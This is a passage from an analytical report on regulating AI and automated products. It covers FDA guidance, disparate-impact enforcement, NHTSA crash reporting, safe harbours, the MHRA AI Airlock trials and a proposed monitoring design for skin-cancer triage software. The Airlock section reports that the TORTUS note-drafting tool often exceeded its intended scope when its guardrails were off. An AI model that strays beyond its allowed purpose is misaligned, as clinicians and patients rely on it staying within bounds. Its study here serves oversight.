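In the United States, officials have also changed how existing laws are applied. A 2016 law exempts some software from medical device rules if it advises clinicians and meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can review the basis for its advice. In 2022 the FDA interpreted the law as generally requiring software to offer several options to qualify. In January 2026 the agency said in guidance that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

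The FDA presented the change as a way to remove unnecessary regulation and encourage innovation. The old interpretation did have the odd effect of letting a developer avoid regulation by adding worse options to a list. Critics of looser rules worry that busy doctors will simply accept a single answer, and that the FDA will never see evidence that the answer is right. Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals adopted without FDA clearance, shows this concern is realistic.

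The FDA issued the guidance without first publishing a draft for comment. Readers can compare it with the 2022 version, but they cannot look up which products have benefited, because the makers do not have to apply. A court challenge would also be difficult, since much of the change is a promise not to enforce.

The principle of disparate impact, which lets regulators challenge neutral lending policies that harm a protected group, has come under much stronger pressure. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the order, the principle pushes organisations to consider race and balance their results instead of treating people as individuals. Civil rights groups reply that it can expose unintended discrimination, which is especially important when a model makes the decision.

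Agencies carried out the order through procedures that gave the public very different opportunities to object:

| Agency | Action | Public comment beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| OCC, which supervises national banks | Stopped examining banks for disparate impact, July 2025 | No |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Proposed that the main credit discrimination law does not cover disparate impact, November 2025 | Yes |
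| Justice Department | Removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds, December 2025 | No |
| Housing department | Proposed withdrawing its own disparate-impact rules, January 2026 | Yes |

The order could not repeal a law or overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on housing, and states can enforce their own laws. Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest less than three months after the order. The principle has therefore survived best where somebody outside the federal government can enforce it, and such enforcement may matter more than how precisely the principle is worded.

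### Weakening the regulator instead of the standard

A government can weaken a standard by cutting the staff, data or enforcement behind it, without changing the standard itself. This works equally well against numerical thresholds and principles. For example, before Northern Rock failed, Britain's financial regulator supervised banks lightly under political pressure without rewriting its principles.

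Political pressure can also weaken enforcement of a numerical threshold without changing the threshold itself. The four-fifths rule was still in the federal hiring guidelines in September 2025, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints. Workers could still sue employers privately, but could no longer expect the agency to investigate.

Staff cuts are even harder to connect to particular decisions. In April 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, saying this would make the agency more efficient and not affect reviewers or inspectors. Critics argued that reviewers depend on the policy and support staff who were leaving. The FDA had already dismissed some device reviewers in February, then within days asked many of them to return. At about the same time, NHTSA lost three of the roughly seven people in its office for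 automation safety, according to press reports.

The public could see how many staff left, but not whether a reviewer then spent less time on a cancer detector's test data. Fewer staff could make reviews less thorough or slower, and companies dislike slow reviews. Outsiders can sometimes challenge staff cuts. In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to dismiss almost 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, and a federal judge stopped it the next day. But that dispute was about the agency's duty to do the work the law requires, and a smaller cut would be much harder to challenge.

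### Fewer crashes in the database

Changes to data can make a product look safer without improving it. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision. Before the new administration took office, its advisers recommended ending this requirement, according to a Reuters story described in Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had reported most of the crashes involving driver assistance, complained that the requirement was unfair.

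NHTSA kept the programme but narrowed it in April 2025. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing, but they must still report it if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must also still report driverless-car crashes that require towing.

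The agency had practical reasons for some of these changes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, even though the agency often took several days to follow up. It estimates that companies will now spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319, partly because they have more experience.

Consumer Reports objected that the agency had cut useful data without addressing companies' failure to report crashes. The estimated loss of data is modest. According to an NHTSA figure published in Carrier Management (2025), 8% of all reported crashes had qualified only because a driver-assistance vehicle needed towing. The Center for Auto Safety's *Revised Crash Reporting Rules Ease Burden on Tesla* puts 240 of Tesla's 2,030 reported crashes, or about 12%, in the exempt category.

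Losing even a modest share of crash reports could decide whether a company meets a numerical threshold. If a regulator used these reports to enforce a crash-rate limit, a fleet 10% above the limit would appear to be about 3% below it after losing 12% of its reports. Researchers could correct for this by removing the exempt crashes from the older data, but Carrier Management found that the column for towing was mostly blank.

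The change was also easy to misunderstand. The law firm Sidley wrote in its summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), that the requirement to report towing had not changed, but it had changed for driver-assistance systems. Members of the public would have had even more trouble noticing the change.

Outsiders also cannot see everything that companies report. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. These are some of the details outsiders most need to judge what went wrong. After a Tesla crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man, the company's report confirmed that driver assistance was on, but other information in it was redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

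NHTSA changed the reporting requirements by sending companies an order. It did not ask for public comments on continuing them until March 2026, and received fourteen. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (NHTSA, 2026) explains why the agency kept the order unchanged. NHTSA refused a request to stop collecting driver-assistance reports, which it said had informed numerous investigations. It also refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The agency plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the public a better chance to object and make the requirements harder for a later government to cut.

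### When a crash creates pressure for stricter rules

Political pressure can also make regulators stricter. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo car hit a motorcyclist in south London, and a photograph spread on social media. Many people treated it as proof that self-driving cars were dangerous, according to a blog post by James O'Malley (2026). Waymo then told O'Malley that a human had been driving.

Even if the software had been driving, one more crash with serious injuries would have lowered Waymo's estimated reduction in such crashes only from 95% to 93%. Suspending the whole American service for three months in response could do more harm than good, because if human drivers covered the same 50 million miles, they would have about ten more such crashes than Waymo.

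One crash affects a new company's safety record more because the record is shorter, but it may still prove little about how safe the fleet is. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about a 19% chance of at least one serious-injury crash in its first million miles.

However, a single crash can reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California suspended the company's permits under a broad power to act against vehicles it considered unsafe, without needing to calculate a crash rate first. It also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator that could act only when a fleet exceeded a numerical limit might have had to wait for more injuries. But a limit fixed in advance would help a regulator explain why it was not suspending a company after one ordinary crash.

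Political pressure can also draw attention to harms that crash rates don't measure. In July 2026 the US transport department told developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's warning that a vehicle that cannot interact safely with emergency crews endangers the public. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The same government has loosened some rules for the vehicles themselves while planning stricter ones for how they drive.

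### Comparing the cases

| Case | What officials altered | How visible it was | Whether opponents can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | The deadline, by two years (proposed) | Very: published proposal with old and new dates | Yes, through comments and then in court |
| Zoox exemption | Vehicle rules, for one company | Very: public application and decision | Yes, through comments and possibly in court |
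| Crash reporting | Which crashes companies must report | Partly: the order is public, but the missing crashes are not | Partly; comments came after the change |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Which software the agency regulates in practice | Partly: the guidance is public, but there is no list of products | With difficulty |
| FDA staff cuts | The people who support and carry out reviews | Slightly: totals are public, but effects on reviews are not | Rarely, except by staff or Congress |
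| Disparate-impact order | Federal enforcement, then agency rules | Partly: the order is public, but abandoned cases may not be | New rules, yes; weak enforcement, rarely |
| EU high-risk duties | The starting dates | Very: published proposal and political debate | Mainly through elected politicians |

Seven hand-picked cases cannot settle which prediction is right. Only the braking delay directly tests a numerical safety threshold, and it is still a proposal. Six of the cases come from one American administration that favoured less regulation, so they show very little about what happens to standards under other governments. The selection also favours changes that somebody noticed, so a table like this would probably miss an inspector who quietly began to approve weaker safety cases.

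The cases still rule out the strongest versions of both predictions. The American government proposed delaying a standard even though it was numerical, and broad wording did not protect the European duties or federal enforcement against disparate impact. The cases also suggest that a standard is easier to defend when it is in binding law, when the data behind it are public, and when more than one body can enforce it. Testing this properly would require a larger set of standards, chosen before their outcomes were known.

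## Does combining thresholds and principles work better than either alone?

Many regulators already combine the two kinds of standard. Aviation's "extremely improbable" rule, for example, is a principle with a one-in-a-billion figure attached. Ideally, the threshold catches measurable failures and the principle catches the rest. But a combination can also give a company two ways to pass, so its effectiveness depends heavily on what happens when a system meets one standard and fails the other. No study appears to have compared combined regimes directly with simpler ones. Most of the evidence comes from mortgages, food safety, pollution and a few supervised trials of AI.

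### A duty with a numerical safe harbour

Under a safe harbour, a company that meets a numerical threshold is treated as complying with a broader duty. A company that misses the threshold may still comply, but it has to show this in some other way. For driverless cars, the duty might be to avoid unreasonable risk, and the threshold might be an injury-crash rate at least 50% below that of human drivers. An established fleet could submit its crash record, while a new one would need a safety case.

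American mortgage law has combined a principle with numerical thresholds since 2014. Lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith effort to establish that a borrower can repay. At first, one of the main ways to satisfy this duty was to avoid certain risky loan terms and keep the borrower's total debt payments to 43% of income. DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020) found that many lenders treated this optional figure as a limit. They estimated that the policy eliminated 15% of the affected market and reduced borrowing for 20% of the remaining borrowers, but would have only slightly reduced defaults during the housing crisis. Regulators have since replaced the debt ratio with a test based on the price of the loan.

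A safe harbour can also protect a company that knows about a dangerous fault. A robotaxi fleet could have an excellent crash rate even if its cars sometimes failed to notice that they were dragging somebody. The regulator can address this by making the safe harbour rebuttable, so that evidence of a specific fault outweighs a good average. But that reduces the company's certainty, and providing certainty was one of the main reasons for offering a numerical threshold.

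### Technical standards

A company that follows official European technical standards gains a presumption of conformity. This works much like a safe harbour, since the company may instead use another method and defend it. Where the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a standard could specify the trial size and the minimum sensitivity.

Choosing that minimum is partly a value judgment. Lowering it from 95% to 90% would let a system miss 100 of every 1,000 cancers instead of 50, perhaps in exchange for fewer false alarms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) object that relying heavily on industry standards leaves private bodies to make value judgments that democratic governments should make. A legislature could meet part of this objection by setting the minimum itself and leaving only the test method to the standards committee.

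Other standards, such as the 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 42001, mostly cover how an organisation manages its AI. A certificate shows that an auditor accepted the company's procedures, but it does not measure how many cancers the company's software misses.

### Indicators that can disprove a safety case

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses data from the road to check the claims in a developer's safety case. The developer attaches safety performance indicators, each with a threshold, to those claims. Crossing a threshold is a sign that the claim may be false, even if nobody has been harmed.

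Suppose a developer claims that its cars almost always leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking, and sets a threshold of one closer pass in 1,000. A fleet that overtakes 10,000 cyclists a week should make no more than about ten close passes in that time. If it makes 25, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer has to find the cause and correct either the cars or the argument. A regulator that waited for serious injuries might take years to notice the same fault.

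UL 4600 does not set an acceptable crash rate, and the developer chooses its own indicators. The developer could choose indicators it expects never to breach, or respond to the 25 close passes by changing its claim to one metre. An assessor can make this harder by keeping every earlier version of the safety case and asking what evidence would show each claim to be false.

### Approval in stages

A regulator can also start with a narrow approval and widen it as data accumulate, as Utah does with AI prescribing, so that early mistakes affect fewer people. But each stage gives the company another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the regulator checks the growing record at five evenly spaced points, using a test that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. If one pass is enough to widen the approval, a system at the limit has about a 13% chance of getting it. Researchers who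 check a medical trial before it ends often demand stronger evidence at the early checks, and a regulator could do the same.

The regulator also has to be able to narrow an approval after widening it. Hospitals that have reorganised their work around a system will be reluctant to give it up, so the regulator should state in advance which results would return the system to an earlier stage of approval.

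### What the supervised trials have found

The most detailed results come from the AI Airlock, a programme run by the British medical regulator, the MHRA. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, which the agency chose from 51 applications and studied between April 2025 and March 2026.

One of them, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the clinician's notes, but is not supposed to influence the diagnosis. About 39% of real notes showed some evidence that it had gone beyond its intended purpose when its guardrails (controls on its output) were inactive, compared with 20% when they were active. One guardrail, against users who try to manipulate the system, worked well in simulated tests but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians were not trying to manipulate it. A separate check that removes invented content worked in both settings.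 A regulator that relied on the simulation alone would have overestimated the first guardrail's benefit to patients.

The trial also showed how hard it is to choose a threshold. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision, about one error in 90. Some of the programme's experts thought automated transcription should do better than one error in 100, but clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy themselves. The MHRA concluded that thresholds should reflect clinical importance as well as statistics. In 100,000 summaries, a rise in spelling mistakes from 1% to 1.1% would be too large to be due to chance but would probably harm nobody. Three wrong drug doses in the same number of summaries could kill patients.

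Another product, Safe Summarisation, drafts discharge summaries for NHS England. Its developers monitor how often it invents or omits information. A planned update must meet thresholds on the same measures before release, and a person must also approve changes. The MHRA found that a second language model could help to grade the summaries but was not enough on its own.

These results are useful for designing a combined regime, but they do not show that such a regime makes patients safer. Four of the seven products went only through simulation workshops, and the companies produced their own case studies. The outside evaluation covered how well the programme ran and what participants thought of it, not patients' health.

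Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has published less about its AI Live Testing trials. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. According to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* (2026), the first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and the second is testing uses such as money-laundering detection and AI agents that make payments. The FCA (2026) expects testing to finish by the end of 2026 and plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

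In October 2026 the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) set out examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the live testing trials. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces a law firm's summary, lists the guidance's subjects as the treatment of customers, governance and operational resilience. Examples can make a principle easier to follow without turning it into a threshold. However, the firms volunteered for the trials, so they may be better prepared than the average lender.

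### Requiring companies to plan for their own risks

Few regulators could give every company as much attention as they give companies in a trial. They can instead use management-based regulation, which requires each company to plan how to control its own risks. In Coglianese and Lazer's theory, limits on harm suit cases where the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, prescribed equipment or methods suit similar companies with stable technology, and management-based regulation suits the remaining cases.

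American meat plants have to make such plans. Each plant identifies the points where contamination could occur and sets a limit for each. For example, a plant that cooks chicken might require an internal temperature of 74°C, check it every hour, and hold back any batch that falls short. The plant chooses the limit, and government inspectors can review the plan, examine the records and take samples.

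The same 1996 rules added a numerical threshold for salmonella. A plant making ground beef failed if more than five of 53 samples tested positive. A plant with a contamination rate at the intended limit of 7.5% would pass about 80% of the time, and one with twice that rate would pass 17% of the time. In 2001 a federal appeals court prevented the government from shutting down a Texas plant for failing these tests. It reasoned that the bacteria could have arrived in the meat the plant bought, so the failures did not prove that the plant itself was insanitary. The government kept testing but used failures as a reason to review a plant's safety plan. AI regulators could face the same objection, since a hospital's poor results may come from blurred photographs and not from the software.

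Pollution laws offer a broader test of planning. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws requiring factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and set goals for reducing the risk. These laws could be quite weak. In Massachusetts, an authorised planner had to certify each plan, but the factory did not have to follow it and the public could not read it.

In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 US plants. Plants subject to laws requiring pollution-reduction plans cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. The study is usually cited for an extra reduction of about 30% that faded after about six years. The effect may have faded because the first plans identified the easy reductions and later ones became routine paperwork.

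The plants reported their own releases, so the result is less certain. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant could therefore appear to improve by measuring less carefully.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend management-based regulation for AI. They compare it to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but works only while somebody holds it. According to a Society for Risk Analysis press release, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), they consider AI too varied for fixed guardrails. This seems right for general-purpose systems with thousands of uses, but less convincing for retinal cameras or robotaxis. A regulator can measure how often those fail, and under Coglianese and Lazer's theory, a limit on the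 harm is then the better choice.

### Who should set the numbers, and when?

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles for the most advanced general-purpose models and adding rules later. They also want regulators to supervise developers closely and quickly build up their own expertise. Their advice depends on seven assumptions, including that many safety practices are still new, that developers can cope with uncertainty, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

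Some of the assumptions behind starting with a principle alone are wrong for established kinds of AI. Researchers have run diagnostic trials with fixed pass marks for years, so a regulator of retinal software has little reason to start that way. The assumptions fit a neural network for flight controls much better, because nobody yet has an accepted way to show that such a network is safe enough.

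Regulators also have to turn the principles into rules eventually. After assessing 20 or 30 safety cases for driverless cars, a regulator might notice that good assessors always ask for the same night-time test, and make that test compulsory. Companies whose approved cars would fail it are likely to object. A fixed date for reviewing the rules would make it harder for the regulator to keep postponing the decision.

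Hadfield and Clark instead propose a market for private regulators. The government would set the outcomes, either as numbers, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or as principles, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents. It would license the regulators, and companies would have to buy services from one of them. The regulators would compete to develop better methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions, and the government would audit their results. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer, and so has an interest in how governments regulate AI.

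A private regulator with many clients could measure rare harms sooner by pooling their data. In Waymo's cities, for example, it would take 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show an improvement on human drivers. Ten small fleets could reach that total by driving 1.4 million miles each. However, a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have a 56% chance of driving its share without such a crash, so it could easily go undetected in the pooled data.

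Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, the same problem that arose when factories in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing and government audits to prevent this. Assigning companies to regulators at random would be a stronger safeguard, but it would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve the methods. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not suit every situation.

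*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) argues against relying on certification before release. Nobody can predict every task, tool and setting that a general-purpose system will encounter, so Stoica wants continuous, independent assessment of what the system does in use, with earlier testing only as a baseline. Companies that monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and fix problems quickly would get a safe harbour. Stoica is a computer scientist who chairs several AI companies.

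This safe harbour would depend on a company's conduct, not its results. It could encourage companies to report faults they might otherwise hide, but it could also protect a diligent company whose product performs badly. Continuous assessment also does little for the first people a system harms. It is better suited to a chatbot whose mistakes somebody can correct than to an aircraft or an insulin pump.

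### A design for a triage system

Suppose a national health service wants software to examine photographs of suspicious skin marks and decide which patients need to see a dermatologist. The regulator adopts a broad principle that the system must not delay the diagnosis of serious skin cancer for any group of patients, compared with the service it replaces. It then adds indicators to show when the system may no longer meet that principle.

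Clinics send in 20,000 photographs each quarter, and 400 of them show a serious cancer. The software refers 8,000 patients and clears 12,000. It found 95% of cancers in the trial before approval, so it should miss about 20 a quarter. For the first six months, dermatologists read every cleared photograph. After that, they read a random 10% of them, mixed with photographs of referred patients so they cannot guess the software's answer.

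| Indicator | Trigger | First response | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers in the 10% sample | 5 in a quarter | Dermatologists read every cleared photograph again | Hospitals |
| Missed cancers diagnosed within a year | 30 from one quarter | The same, and the company runs a new trial | National cancer registry |
| Missed cancers in patients with darker skin, diagnosed within a year | 4 from one year | Dermatologists read all these patients' photographs | Cancer registry and hospitals |
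| Photographs the software cannot grade | 5% in a month | Hospitals check cameras and staff training | Hospitals |
| Patients referred | 45% in a month | The regulator checks waiting times and recent updates | Hospitals |

The first indicator gives an early but weak warning. If the software's sensitivity fell to 90%, it would miss 40 cancers a quarter, and about four would be in the sample. The sample would have a 37% chance of reaching the trigger in any one quarter and about an 84% chance of doing so at least once within a year. The cancer registry would detect the same fall 96% of the time from one quarter's patients, but a year later. False alarms would occur in about 5% of quarters for the sample and 2% for the registry. These calculations assume that dermatologists recognise every cancer in the sample and that the missed cancers come to light within a year.

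Small groups are harder to protect. If 32 of the year's 1,600 cancers are in patients with darker skin, the third trigger would detect a fall in sensitivity to 80% about 91% of the time, but a fall to 90% only 40% of the time. The regulator could add results from other countries if the cameras and patients were similar enough. Participants in the AI Airlock discussed this option for DeepX, a real product for skin-cancer triage.

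Reaching a trigger would start a review but would not prove that the company had broken the principle. The regulator could also act when every indicator looked normal, for example if patients complained that the software's letters had discouraged them from coming back when a mark changed. If normal indicators gave the company a complete safe harbour, the regulator could do nothing about those letters.

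### Where gaming could still enter

The company's best opportunity would come before approval, when it negotiates the triggers. If sensitivity fell to 90%, raising the first trigger from five missed cancers to eight would cut the chance of detecting the fall each quarter from 37% to about 5%. Because this change might look like a minor concession to avoid false alarms, the regulator should publish these probabilities along with the triggers.

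After approval, the company could program the software to refuse the hardest photographs, up to just under 5% of the total, to improve its results on the rest. The regulator could require clinics to refer every patient whose photograph the software refuses. The company could also release an update after a bad quarter and argue that the old results no longer apply. The count should carry over unless a new trial shows that the update has fixed the problem.

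Hospitals could also game the design, since they hold much of the data. If the sample contains a fifth missed cancer, their dermatologists have to read 12,000 photographs a quarter instead of 1,200. A busy department that has already found four would have a strong reason to classify the next doubtful case as harmless. Sending doubtful cases to another hospital, without revealing how many missed cancers the first has found, would remove most of that temptation.
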